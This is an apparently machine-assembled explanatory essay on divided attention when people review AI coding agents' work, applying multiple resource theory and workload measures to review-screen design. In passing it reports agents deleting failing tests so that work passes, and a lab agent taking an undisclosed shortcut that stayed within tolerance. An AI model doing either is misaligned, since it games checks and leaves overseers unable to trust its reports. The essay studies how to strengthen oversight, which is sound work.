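# Divided attention in the human oversight of AI agents, and how to design review interfaces around it

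## What the overseer of an AI agent has to watch

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues from a 2025 research seminar, defines human oversight of AI as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce the risks sufficiently. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer is the person responsible for checking the system's work and stopping or correcting it. They often have to watch both the work itself and a set of displays that report how the system is doing. Designers add these displays to help with the checking, but the displays also draw some of the overseer's limited attention away from the work.

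The competition for attention is sharpest with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools, a browser or a computer. In the usual design, according to Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a large language model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan with software tools, memory and outside services. The user therefore delegates the choice of method as well as the work, and errors can arise when the goal becomes a plan or when the plan becomes action. Programmers were the first to use agents at scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that software engineering made up nearly half of all tool use through the company's public programming interface in early 2026.

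### A reviewer with two panels

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to build a page where customers can download past invoices. The agent reads the existing code, writes a plan, edits six files, runs the tests and submits the change. A reviewer must decide whether to accept it. The screen shows the changed code in the left panel and, in the right panel, the agent's plan, a log of its commands and stated reasons, the test results, and a risk score from a separate model. The plan is sensible, the log is long, every test has passed, and the risk score is low.

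The fourth file contains an error. When a customer follows a link in an old e-mail, the code takes a separate branch that never checks whether the invoice belongs to that customer. Anyone who changes the number in the link can read a stranger's invoice. No test covers this branch. The error is visible in the left panel, but nothing in the right panel points to it.

Missing permission checks on untested branches are an ordinary fault in agents' code. GitHub's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* lists them among the errors that agents leave in code that compiles and passes every test. Review screens that show the agent's log beside the changed code are ordinary too. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) announced one with the session log next to the tab of changed files. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*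 explains that the log contains the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, and that each saved change links back to it. OpenAI's *Review* documents a similar pane for inspecting code changes in its Codex app. Risk scores are also in use at Meta, where a language model estimates the probability that a code change will cause a production incident, as Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. For the riskiest 5% of changes, the review screen shows a warning and highlights the suspect lines.

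An agent's output is whatever it produces or changes. In the example, the output is six files of code, but in other cases it could be a text, a purchase or a deleted record. A diagnostic display shows information about the agent rather than its output, such as a plan, a log, a risk score or an alert. Test results are a borderline case because they concern the code, but they count as diagnostics because a reviewer can read them without reading any code.

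There are good reasons to have the right-hand panel. Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, point out that an agent's behaviour is hard to understand from the final code alone and that raw logs are hard to inspect, so their tool turns the logs into timelines. Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology laboratory in which an error was visible in the record of the run but not in the output. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group, but its answer fell within the accepted tolerance because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's. The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Reviewers still need to check the output, because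 they will miss the unprotected invoices if they look only at the diagnostics.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People oversee agents in three main ways, and most users mix them.

One way to oversee an agent is to approve its actions individually. The agent pauses before it runs a command or edits a file, and waits for the overseer to approve or reject the action. This is the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It lets the overseer catch actions that code review would miss, because a command can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any sign in the finished code. Many users come to rely on it less. In Anthropic's data, newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

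Overseers who still get approval requests do not always read them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, and the difference could be due to chance. These figures reflect self-reported habits and do not measure the catch rate, the share of errors that an overseer detects.

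Overseers can also watch the agent as it works and interrupt when it goes astray. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely did this. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at the logs only glanced at them. Yet 57% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed a year later said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Part of the gap is probably due to wording, since keeping an eye on output is less work than reading a log. Differences in the tasks may also contribute, since the interviewed developers cut their work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company.

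The length of a run affects how easily an overseer can watch all of it. Anthropic found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch in full. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The third way is to review finished work, as the reviewer of the invoice page does. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about this form of oversight more than any other. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Corrections add to the work, because an agent that fixes one fault may alter other parts of the code, and the reviewer then has to read it all again.

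Some researchers also count setting permissions, writing standing instructions, and agreeing on a plan as oversight. This preparation can prevent many errors, but it happens before there is any output to inspect, so the overseer does not yet have to divide attention between the output and the display.

The conflict differs between approval requests, live watching, and reviews of finished work. An approval request interrupts whatever the overseer was doing. During live watching, both panels change at the same time and at the agent's pace. In a review of finished work, neither panel changes, and the reviewer decides where to look and for how long.

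### What dividing attention costs

Divided attention broadly means any situation in which a person has to attend to more than one piece of information at once, according to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Divided attention*. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental capacity. When two tasks overlap in time, people typically become slower and make more errors on one or both, according to the review *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control*. Psychologists often attribute this loss to a limit on central processes, the decision-making that comes between perceiving something and acting on it. Multiple resource theory covers how interference also depends on how similar the tasks are in the capacities they use.

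The standard measure of the loss is the dual-task decrement:

decrement = performance on a task done alone − performance on the same task with a second task added

Both terms are necessary. A low score on the combined tasks could mean only that the main task is hard, so *Effects of total sleep deprivation on divided attention performance* requires a comparison with the task done alone. The order of subtraction depends on whether a higher score means better or worse performance. *Think outside the box*, an article on testing athletes after knee surgery, shows the calculation for a single-leg hop with and without a mental task. For distance, the score with the mental task is subtracted from the score without it, and the order is reversed for a scale on which higher numbers mean more faults.

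In a hypothetical test of code review, someone plants 20 known errors in a set of code changes. Reviewers who see only the code find 14 of them, or 70%. Comparable reviewers who also have to follow the log and the test results find 11, or 55%, a decrement of 15 percentage points.

A hopping athlete's mental task has no bearing on the hop, however, whereas an agent's log may help the reviewer find an error. The 15-point drop is therefore a net figure. Perhaps reviewers with the log found two errors that reviewers of the code alone had overlooked, but missed five that they would otherwise have found (14 + 2 − 5 = 11). A display can be accurate, relevant and useful on some errors, and still lower the overall catch rate. The practical question about any diagnostic is whether it exposes more errors than it causes people to miss.

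### How a diagnostic display can hide an error

A display can cost the reviewer an error by three routes.

The simplest problem is that a reviewer who is reading the log can't read another file at the same time. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the gaze of 37 people doing code review tasks with help from either a peer or Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. With Copilot, participants put more visual effort into evaluating outputs and errors than with a peer, and they looked more at the pane showing the project's file structure. Gaze measurements can't show whether they missed more errors as a result.

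The display can also use up the reviewer's mental capacity. A reviewer may look at the faulty branch but not notice the missing check, because they are still holding the agent's plan in mind and trying to work out why it changed course at step 40. Traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did and the reasons they gave, can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, for an answer consisting of two city names. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the overseer has to track the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions all at once, and that current interfaces do not support this load on working memory.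 In the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, although most respondents also said that agents had reduced their workload overall. These ratings are evidence of effort, but they do not yet link that effort to missed errors.

A reviewer may also rely on a reassuring indicator instead of inspecting the work, and stop reading after seeing that all tests have passed. Dhanorkar and colleagues found this repeatedly among the developers they studied, who treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct and the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. One developer said that test results were easier to review than code. The indicator may be truthful, as it is for the invoice page, where the tests did pass, but it can also be worthless. GitHub's guide warns that some agents respond to failing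 tests by deleting them.

A reviewer may miss a faulty line because they were looking at the log, or because they saw the tests pass and stopped reading. These causes are easy to confuse because both leave the same gaze record, with no glance at the line. Hiding the test results would separate them, since only a reviewer who had relied on the tests would have a new reason to return to the code. The distinction matters for design because a better arrangement of panels won't help a reviewer who has already decided that the code is fine.

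### Shortage of time and shortage of skill

Overseers also miss errors for reasons unrelated to displays. GitHub says one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. A reviewer with ten minutes for six files may never reach the fourth, with or without a log. Reviewers can also lack the skill to spot errors. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about shipping a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit", so more attention would not have helped much.

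An experiment can in principle separate these causes by giving equally skilled reviewers the same errors and the same amount of time, with and without the right panel. Any difference in the catch rate is then due to the panel. Outside an experiment, the causes overlap. A reviewer who is short of time has more reason to trust a green test result, and one who cannot read the language has little else to go on. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much, too fast, rather than as laziness.

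### Evidence from cockpits, cars and control rooms

Much of the theory of divided attention in supervision comes from aviation, driving and process control. Applying it to AI agents is reasonable, since pilots and plant operators are also responsible for a process that automation largely runs, and have instruments that show what the automation is doing. In a talk at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems of overseeing AI are not new.

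Some of the findings from driving and flying may not carry over to agents. A pilot can take in a dial at a glance, but a reviewer has to read an agent's log. Agents also generate intermediate steps faster than people can review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and their failures look plausible. An overheating engine pushes a needle out of its normal range, while the faulty invoice code compiles, runs and looks much like the correct code around it. However, someone reviewing finished code can stop and reread the file, whereas a driver who looks away from the road for two seconds can't go back to see what they missed. The findings therefore probably apply better to watching an agent live than to reviewing its finished work.

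## How two tasks compete for the same mental capacity

Some displays take more of an overseer's attention than others. The reviewer of the invoice page can hear a tone while reading code, but can't read code and the agent's log at the same time. According to multiple resource theory, this is because reading the log uses the same visual and verbal processing as reading code, while hearing a tone mostly does not. The theory grew out of an older one in which every task drew on a single supply of mental capacity.

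### A single pool of effort

*Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) describes attention as a limited supply of mental effort that people divide among their tasks. Drivers usually stop talking to a passenger when they have to turn into traffic, because the turn takes up effort that the conversation needs. In this model, interference between two tasks depends only on how much effort they demand, not on what kind of tasks they are.

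Kahneman thought that two tasks can interfere with each other even before a person runs out of effort. As work gets harder, people put in more effort, but the increase is smaller than the work requires, so the shortfall grows. Suppose a person puts 2.9 units of effort into a task that requires 3, but only 5 units into two such tasks done together, which require 6. The total shortfall is then 0.2 units when the person does the tasks one after the other, and 1 unit when they do them together.

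Trying harder may not close the gap. Kahneman and two colleagues gave people an easy task and a harder one, with either two or ten cents at stake on each trial. They measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. The larger sum had a marginal effect on the easy task and none on the harder one. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive. If the result carries over to code review, giving reviewers less to read will help more than asking them to concentrate.

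The theory of a single pool is hard to test, however. Meyer and Kieras (1997), in *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action*, quote the psychologist Allport's complaint that the idea is circular, because researchers see two tasks interfere, conclude that both need "attention", and then explain the interference by a shortage of attention. *Is attention really effort?* (2018), which retraces Kahneman's argument, objects that his book does not clearly define effort.

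Kahneman's book also contains good evidence that a single pool of capacity is not enough to explain how tasks compete. In an experiment that Brooks published in 1968, people saw a line drawing, then went round its corners from memory and classified each one as lying at the extreme top or bottom, or not. They answered by saying "yes" or "no", by tapping, or by pointing to printed words. Pointing was much harder than the other two. Brooks also had people recall a sentence and classify each word as a noun or not. They answered in the same three ways, but speaking was by far the hardest. If pointing took more effort than speaking, it should have been harder in both tasks. Instead, pointing interfered with picturing the drawing, and speaking interfered with reciting the sentence.

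Kahneman called such clashes structural interference and measured them by a subtraction:

structural interference = demand of two tasks done together − sum of their demands when done separately

### Wickens's four dimensions

*Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, Wickens's 2008 history of the theory, traces his effort to identify the structures to an analysis of more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once. In some pairs, making one task harder did not worsen performance on the other. Separate resources explain this result more easily than a single pool, in which the harder task should take effort away from the other. The analysis produced three dimensions on which tasks can differ, and Wickens later added a fourth.

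One dimension is the stage of processing. Perceiving and thinking, including holding things in working memory, share one set of resources, while choosing and carrying out an action use another. A reviewer can scroll while reading the code, but reading the log competes with reading the code because both require perception and thought.

Tasks also differ in their code, which is either verbal or spatial. A written plan is verbal, and a map of the folders the agent has changed is spatial. Mitchell and colleagues say an overseer has to track several things, from the agent's reasoning to its tool calls. Most of these normally arrive as text, so they compete with source code for verbal resources.

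The modality dimension separates seeing from hearing, and it applies only to perception. An agent that is about to delete a file could warn the overseer with a pop-up or a spoken message. The spoken message lets the overseer keep looking at the code, but understanding it still takes verbal thought.

Wickens divides vision into two channels, focal and ambient. Focal vision, which mostly uses the centre of the gaze, is needed for fine detail and reading. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and handles movement and orientation. Drivers use it to stay in their lane while glancing down at the dashboard. An overseer can't read a risk score in peripheral vision, but might notice a bar growing there.

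Wickens chose the dimensions because each one matches both a division in the brain's anatomy and a decision designers have to make, such as whether to use speech or text, or a graph or digits. The number four is not settled. Wickens describes a version by Boles that has 17 separate resources, and it also predicts larger losses for tasks that overlap more. But Wickens's version has stayed in use because of its link to design decisions. *HeadRoom* (2026), which describes software that picks the best channel for a notification, uses it to predict that a visual alert disrupts people more than an equivalent sound when they are already busy looking at something.

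### Scoring four displays

Wickens turned the theory into a short calculation:

interference (0 to 8) = demand (0 to 4) + conflict (0 to 4)

The demand part is the sum of the two tasks' scores, where a task scores 0 if it is automated, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The conflict part is the number of dimensions, out of four, on which both tasks use the same resource.

Wickens did not apply this formula to code review, so the scores below rest on illustrative codes, not measurements. Reading the changed code and reading the log get the same codes. Both are difficult and use perception and thought, words, the eyes and focal vision. The "difficult" rating for the log seems fair while the agent is working. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that coding agents generate 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and that an average adult reads about 5.3.

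| Display added to the code | Demand | Dimensions shared with reading code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text log | 2 + 2 = 4 | stage, code, modality, visual channel = 4 | 8 |
| Spatial gauge at the edge of the screen | 2 + 1 = 3 | stage, modality = 2 | 5 |
| Spoken alert | 2 + 1 = 3 | stage, code = 2 | 5 |
| Simple tone | 2 + 0 = 2 | stage = 1 | 3 |

The log gets the highest score the formula allows. The gauge and the spoken alert tie for different reasons, since the reviewer still has to look at the gauge and process the words of the alert. The tone scores lowest, but only if the reviewer knows what it means without thinking. If the reviewer has to work out which of several tones played, the task is no longer automated and the total rises to at least 4.

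The formula measures only how much mental capacity a display takes up, not how useful it is. A tone could signal that the agent has finished, but it would not help the reviewer find the missing permission check, whereas a log that scores 8 might.

### Why a gauge can conflict as much as a log

The simple count gives every shared dimension the same weight. *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control* (Horrey and Wickens, 2003) refines it by assigning a separate conflict value to each pair of resources. It uses eight resources: focal and ambient vision, spatial and verbal hearing, spatial and verbal thought, and spatial and verbal response. The scale runs from 0, for two demands that people can combine perfectly, to 1, for two they can't combine at all, such as two spoken answers. The lowest value in the matrix is 0.2, because Horrey and Wickens assumed that doing two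 things at once always causes some interference.

The conflict between two tasks is the sum of the conflict values for every pairing of a resource used by one task with a resource used by the other. Suppose that code review uses focal vision, verbal thought and a manual response, which counts as spatial in the model. The columns below show how much each of these three resources conflicts with those that a second display might need. Horrey and Wickens printed only half of their matrix, so the sums here use its mirror image for the other half.

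| Code review uses | Ambient vision | Spatial thought | Focal vision | Verbal thought | Verbal hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal vision | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Verbal thought | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Manual response | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

A gauge that the reviewer only glimpses uses ambient vision alone, so the conflict is 1.5. If the reviewer has to interpret the gauge, for example to judge whether the agent has strayed too far from its plan, it also requires spatial thought, and the conflict rises to 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4. The text log requires focal vision and verbal thought, so its conflict is also 3.4 (1.7 + 1.7). A spoken message that the reviewer has to understand has a conflict of 1.3 + 1.7 = 3.0, only slightly lower than the log's.

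The exact tie between gauge and log is not very reliable, because the matrix seems to contain an error. It gives ambient vision a stronger conflict with verbal thought (0.7) than with spatial thought (0.5), although Horrey and Wickens say in a footnote that ambient vision is essentially spatial. If someone swapped the labels of the two visual channels by mistake, the log should score 3.6 and the interpreted gauge 3.2. The glimpsed gauge scores 1.5 either way.

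So how much a gauge reduces conflict depends much more on whether people have to think about it than on whether it is a picture or text. Replacing a log with a dashboard of dials may achieve little if the reviewer has to reason about each dial. However, the full model adds a score for demand to these conflict values, and a long log would normally score worse on demand than a gauge.

### How well the model predicted driving

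Horrey and Wickens tested their model on 25 people in a driving simulator. The participants drove on city streets, straight country roads and winding country roads while reading back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits. The numbers appeared on a display just below the horizon or on a screen near the middle of the dashboard, or they came through the car's speakers. Horrey and Wickens told the drivers to put safe driving first. For each of the nine combinations of road type and presentation method, they compared the predicted interference with the dual-task decrement they measured.

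How well the model fit the results depended greatly on the measure. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how much more slowly drivers reacted to hazards, but hazards were rare, so Horrey and Wickens averaged over the types of road. That left only three data points, and a straight line will often pass close to three points. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in response times on the phone numbers, and Wickens gives 92% for the same task in the 2008 history, using a slightly modified formula. The model accounted for only 2% of the variation in lane keeping.

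Horrey and Wickens attribute the model's failure on lane keeping to the drivers' priorities. The drivers protected their steering and did worse on the phone task and at detecting hazards. Wickens later added that this version of the model left out the difference between focal and ambient vision, which is odd, because the published matrix has a column for each.

The difference between the effects on steering and on hazard detection may matter more for oversight than the percentages do. Drivers kept up their steering, which is continuous and visible, but got worse at noticing rare hazards, even though their instructions covered both. A code reviewer could likewise finish all six files on time but miss the one faulty branch. This is a guess by analogy, but it suggests that a steady pace of review is poor evidence that an extra display does no harm.

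A more recent test supports the general form of the model. El Iskandarani, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Multiple Resource Theory Approach to Modeling Dual-Task Interference in VR*, had 39 people track a target while doing a digit task in virtual reality. They started with a model based only on task demand. Adding resource conflict improved the fit, and adding a penalty for the visual angle between the tasks improved it further. Performance fell more on the digit task than on the tracking task, which the researchers attributed to task priorities. The improvement from adding resource conflict matters most to the dispute with Kahneman's single-pool theory, because a model with one undivided pool would not need that term.

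None of these experiments involved reviewing an AI agent's work. Following a target and reading back digits are also much simpler than judging whether a branch of code needs a permission check.

### Taking turns instead of sharing

Kahneman's and Wickens's models both assume that people can split a resource between two tasks at once. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) argues that some mental operations can be carried out for only one task at a time, so one has to wait for the other.

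The main evidence comes from experiments in which two signals, such as a tone and then a letter, arrive in quick succession and each needs its own fast response. The shorter the gap between them, the slower the second response. At very short gaps, presenting the second signal a tenth of a second sooner adds about a tenth of a second to the reaction time, so the response comes no earlier. Pashler compares this to entering a bank behind another customer when only one teller is on duty. Choosing a response has to queue in this way, and retrieving anything from memory probably does too. Recognising letters and shapes does not have to queue, but it has its own limits, which are at least partly specific to each sense.

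This single-channel account also suggests that people who seem to share attention smoothly between long tasks in studies may be switching between them. If a plumber works for Jane in the morning and John in the afternoon, Jane and John appear to have shared the plumber when we look at the whole day, even though the plumber was only in one house at a time. Similarly, scores averaged over minutes can't distinguish sharing attention from switching it.

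Meyer and Kieras doubt that the queue is built into the mind. They point out that the instructions in many of these experiments were to respond to the first signal before the second, so participants had to hold back the second response whether or not their minds required it. An experiment by Schumacher and colleagues supports this objection. They had people respond to lights with finger presses and to tones with spoken answers, doing both tasks together and treating them as equally important. The interference disappeared by the fifth day of practice. When the researchers then told the same people to put the tones first, the delay came back.

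*Threaded Cognition* (Salvucci and Taatgen, 2008) tries to account for both results. It proposes that each mental resource serves one request at a time, but that several resources can work in parallel. It compares the mind to a cook. Fish can bake while pasta boils, but the fish and a cake can't share the oven if they need different temperatures, and the cook can't attend to two dishes at once. The kitchen equipment corresponds to vision, hearing, the hands and factual memory, and the cook to a central process that takes about 50 milliseconds to start each new step. Tasks that need different resources therefore rarely delay each other for long, as the practised participants showed.

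For a reviewer with code in one panel and a log in the other, all three theories predict interference. They disagree about its form and about what would reduce it:

- Multiple resource theory treats two reading tasks as close to the worst possible combination. Turning the log into speech or a picture should help, because it reduces the overlap.
- In Pashler's account, the reviewer understands one text at a time, because making sense of either text involves retrieving things from memory. Speech would free the eyes, but the two streams would still queue for retrieval.
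- Threaded cognition predicts queues for both the eyes and memory. Practice should shorten the queue for memory, because people gradually stop having to recall how to do each task, but it can't make the eyes read two texts at once.

The theories also differ on what happens when a reviewer returns to the code with the agent's plan still in mind. Wickens's model treats remembering the plan and reading the code as two tasks that compete for verbal thought. Pashler reviews experiments in which people held a list in memory while doing another task. The list slowed that task only slightly as long as it was much shorter than the longest list they could remember. A short plan may therefore slow the reviewer only slightly, while a plan with forty steps might leave too little memory for what they need to remember about the code.

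Tests of the advice to move information to another sense have given mixed results. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* describes an experiment in which 11 people, mostly emergency workers, steered a robot to find and defuse threats while doing a memory test. Presenting one or both tasks by sound made no significant difference to performance or workload, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Exploring Object Recall in an Object-Rich AR Office Scene* (2026) cites evidence that tasks in different senses still impair each other, including the finding that phone conversations make people worse at driving. A spoken alert is probably better than a second text, but it still interferes with the main task.

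Touch is another possible channel, though Wickens's four dimensions do not include it and he lists it among the theory's open problems. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibration cues for drivers of autonomous cars, cites earlier evidence that such cues reach people who are busy looking and listening, and add less workload than visual cues. A vibration can alert an overseer that an agent needs attention, but it can convey little about why.

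### Where the scores stop being useful

The scores are useful only for comparisons. A total of 8 means more interference than a total of 5, but it does not predict how many errors will be missed, and no score separates acceptable displays from dangerous ones. The total also does not show which of the two tasks will suffer. That depends on which task the person favours, and Wickens notes that people often choose badly, for example when an interruption draws them away from something more important.

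The scores also depend on who assigns the codes. Horrey and Wickens say that coding takes some expertise, and their own choices show how much room there is for judgment. They gave the phone task a total demand of 6 when drivers heard the numbers but 3 when drivers read them just below the horizon. By the same reasoning, a long spoken log could be more demanding than a written one, in which case using speech would raise the demand score by as much as it lowers the conflict score.

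Some interference comes from confusion rather than limited resources. According to Wickens, people confuse two tasks that contain similar material, such as two sets of digits. A reviewer might similarly confuse the current version of a function with an earlier version quoted in a log beside it. Combining information in one object can reduce interference, because people find it easier to take in two features of one object than features of two separate objects. A warning colour on the suspect line itself might therefore be easier to take in than the same warning in another panel.

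Wickens's final restriction is that the theory is useful mainly when two tasks together demand more than a person can supply. This conflicts with Kahneman's view that interference starts well below that limit. The restriction is also hard to apply, because no single scale shows where the limit lies and the usual measures of workload mostly do not distinguish between resources.

The scores should therefore apply most directly to live watching, where the agent sets the pace. A reviewer of finished work can avoid overload by reading the code first and the log afterwards, but this takes longer, and they may forget some of the code in between. If a deadline or a queue of other changes leaves no time for this, the two texts again compete for the reviewer's attention.

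Even a good coding of the tasks would leave much of the variation unexplained. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) found that when two tasks overlap, each still consists of the same mental steps, but the order in which people combine them varies from trial to trial. That order predicted how fast and how accurately people did the first task. The same log may therefore reduce speed and accuracy by different amounts for two reviewers with the same screen, or for one reviewer on different days.

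## How to measure workload and the quality of oversight

The same display can affect two reviewers differently, so a designer has to measure its effects on real people. Most established instruments measure workload, using people's ratings, a small extra task, or recordings of the eyes and heart. These methods don't show how many errors reviewers miss, so a test of oversight also needs errors the experimenter already knows about.

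### Ratings with the NASA-TLX

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland describe the 16 experiments behind it, in which people rated ten possible factors in workload. The final version has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), own performance, effort and frustration.

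The manual from NASA explains the scoring. After the task, the person marks each scale on a line, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. They then compare the scales in pairs, 15 in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is:

workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

The reviewer of the invoice page might give these answers:

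| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives a raw score of 290 ÷ 6 = 48. The raw score is lower partly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts as much as mental demand. Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two methods. Raw scoring was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers could use either method.

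Hart notes that doing a very different task just beforehand can influence the ratings, and that people adjust how they use the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. A score of 64 in one experiment may therefore not mean the same as 64 in another. According to *Design Matters* (2025), differences in how researchers draw the scales and round the answers may also bias results.

The performance scale is a particular problem for oversight because a reviewer who overlooked the missing permission check will probably think the review went well. If they learned of the error before filling in the form and changed their performance rating from 30 to 90, their workload score would rise from 64 to 72 for the same review.

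The six scales can help show whether a reviewer was short of time or found the material hard. But none of them separates verbal from spatial work, so they can't show whether the reviewer had too much to read or too much to picture.

### Spare capacity and the detection response task

A secondary task tests how much capacity the main task leaves over. Wickens distinguishes a lower region of demand, where people have spare capacity to deal with the unexpected, from an upper region, where demand exceeds capacity and performance breaks down. Researchers sometimes call the boundary the "red line". A reviewer just below it may catch as many errors as ever but have little capacity left for an urgent alert. A secondary task can reveal this shortage before the catch rate falls.

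Nobody has established a threshold for excessive workload on the NASA-TLX that holds across different tasks. Hart found few studies that had proposed one. A designer can say that one screen produced higher ratings than another, but not that a score of 64 is too high.

The detection response task is a standard secondary task for research on drivers, defined in *Road vehicles* (2016) from the International Organization for Standardization. The participant presses a button whenever they notice a signal, such as a light or a vibration. In the version TU Darmstadt uses, each signal lasts up to one second, and the next one follows after a random interval of three to five seconds. A response counts as a hit if it starts between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal begins. Slower responses and a lower hit rate normally indicate a higher load.

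Using the hands for another task can also slow the response. ISO advises caution when the task under study needs one or more manual inputs per second, which could happen when a reviewer scrolls quickly through a log. An overseer who has lost interest in the agent might also respond as slowly as one who is overloaded. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, mention an experiment whose researchers interpreted worse detection during automated driving as a sign of lower workload.

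The task mainly measures cognitive load, the demand on planning, decisions and working memory, which ISO treats as one limited resource that is not tied to any sense. A later draft standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), combines the task with a "box task" to separate cognitive load from visual and manual load. Participants use a steering wheel and a pedal to keep a moving box between two fixed squares while also responding to a vibration. Poor control of the box indicates visual and manual load, and slow responses to the vibration indicate cognitive load.

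A finer diagnosis would need a set of secondary tasks, each drawing on a known resource. Derrick and Wickens (1984), in *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, wrote that no validated set existed. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, instead used a measure of processing efficiency to study the burden on people when a system shows them more of its workings. They presented data from only one participant.

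A secondary task uses some of the capacity it is supposed to measure, so it is safer to measure catch rates in separate sessions without that task.

### Eyes and heart

Eye tracking shows where a reviewer looked and for how long. In oversight, it is mainly useful for checking whether they looked at the faulty branch, though it can't show whether they understood it. Many trackers also record blinks and pupil size. Vasta and Biondi list wider pupils and more frequent blinking as signs of high workload. But pupils also react to light, so looking from a dark code panel to a white log can change their size without any change in effort. Blinking is ambiguous too, because people tend to blink less when they read closely.

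Under load, the heart usually beats faster and the time between beats varies less. A common measure of this variation is the root mean square of successive differences. For example, intervals of 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds differ by 20, 30 and 20, so the result is √((400 + 900 + 400) ÷ 3), or about 24 milliseconds. Movement, breathing and stress can also affect heart measures. Derrick and Wickens told their 22 participants not to change posture during a task but still excluded three because their heart data were incomplete.

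Those participants did four simple tasks alone and in every pairing, including a task paired with a second copy of itself. Their performance suffered much less when they tracked a cursor while doing an auditory memory task than when they did two of the memory tasks at once. Yet the heart measure indicated a higher load for the first pair, where variability fell by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.17 for the second. Part of this difference may come from the tracking task, which produced a drop of 0.41 on its own.

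According to Wickens, neither pupil size nor heart measures generally show which mental resource is overloaded. They don't always agree with each other either. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes research in which people's ratings and the data from five physiological sensors were largely unrelated. In four simulation studies the paper discusses, every increase in demand raised both the ratings and at least one physiological measure, but the pattern differed between settings. A measure that works for drone operators may therefore not work for code reviewers.

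### When ratings and performance move apart

Reviewers may not perform best on the screen they find easiest. Derrick and Wickens found that participants did much worse on a hard version of a tracking task than on the easy one, with a loss of 3.35 on a scale that allows comparisons between tasks. When participants combined the easy version with an easy tone-judgment task, the average loss was only 0.92. Yet they ranked the combination as harder than hard tracking alone, with average positions of 13.0 and 9.1 when all 18 tasks were ordered from easiest to hardest.

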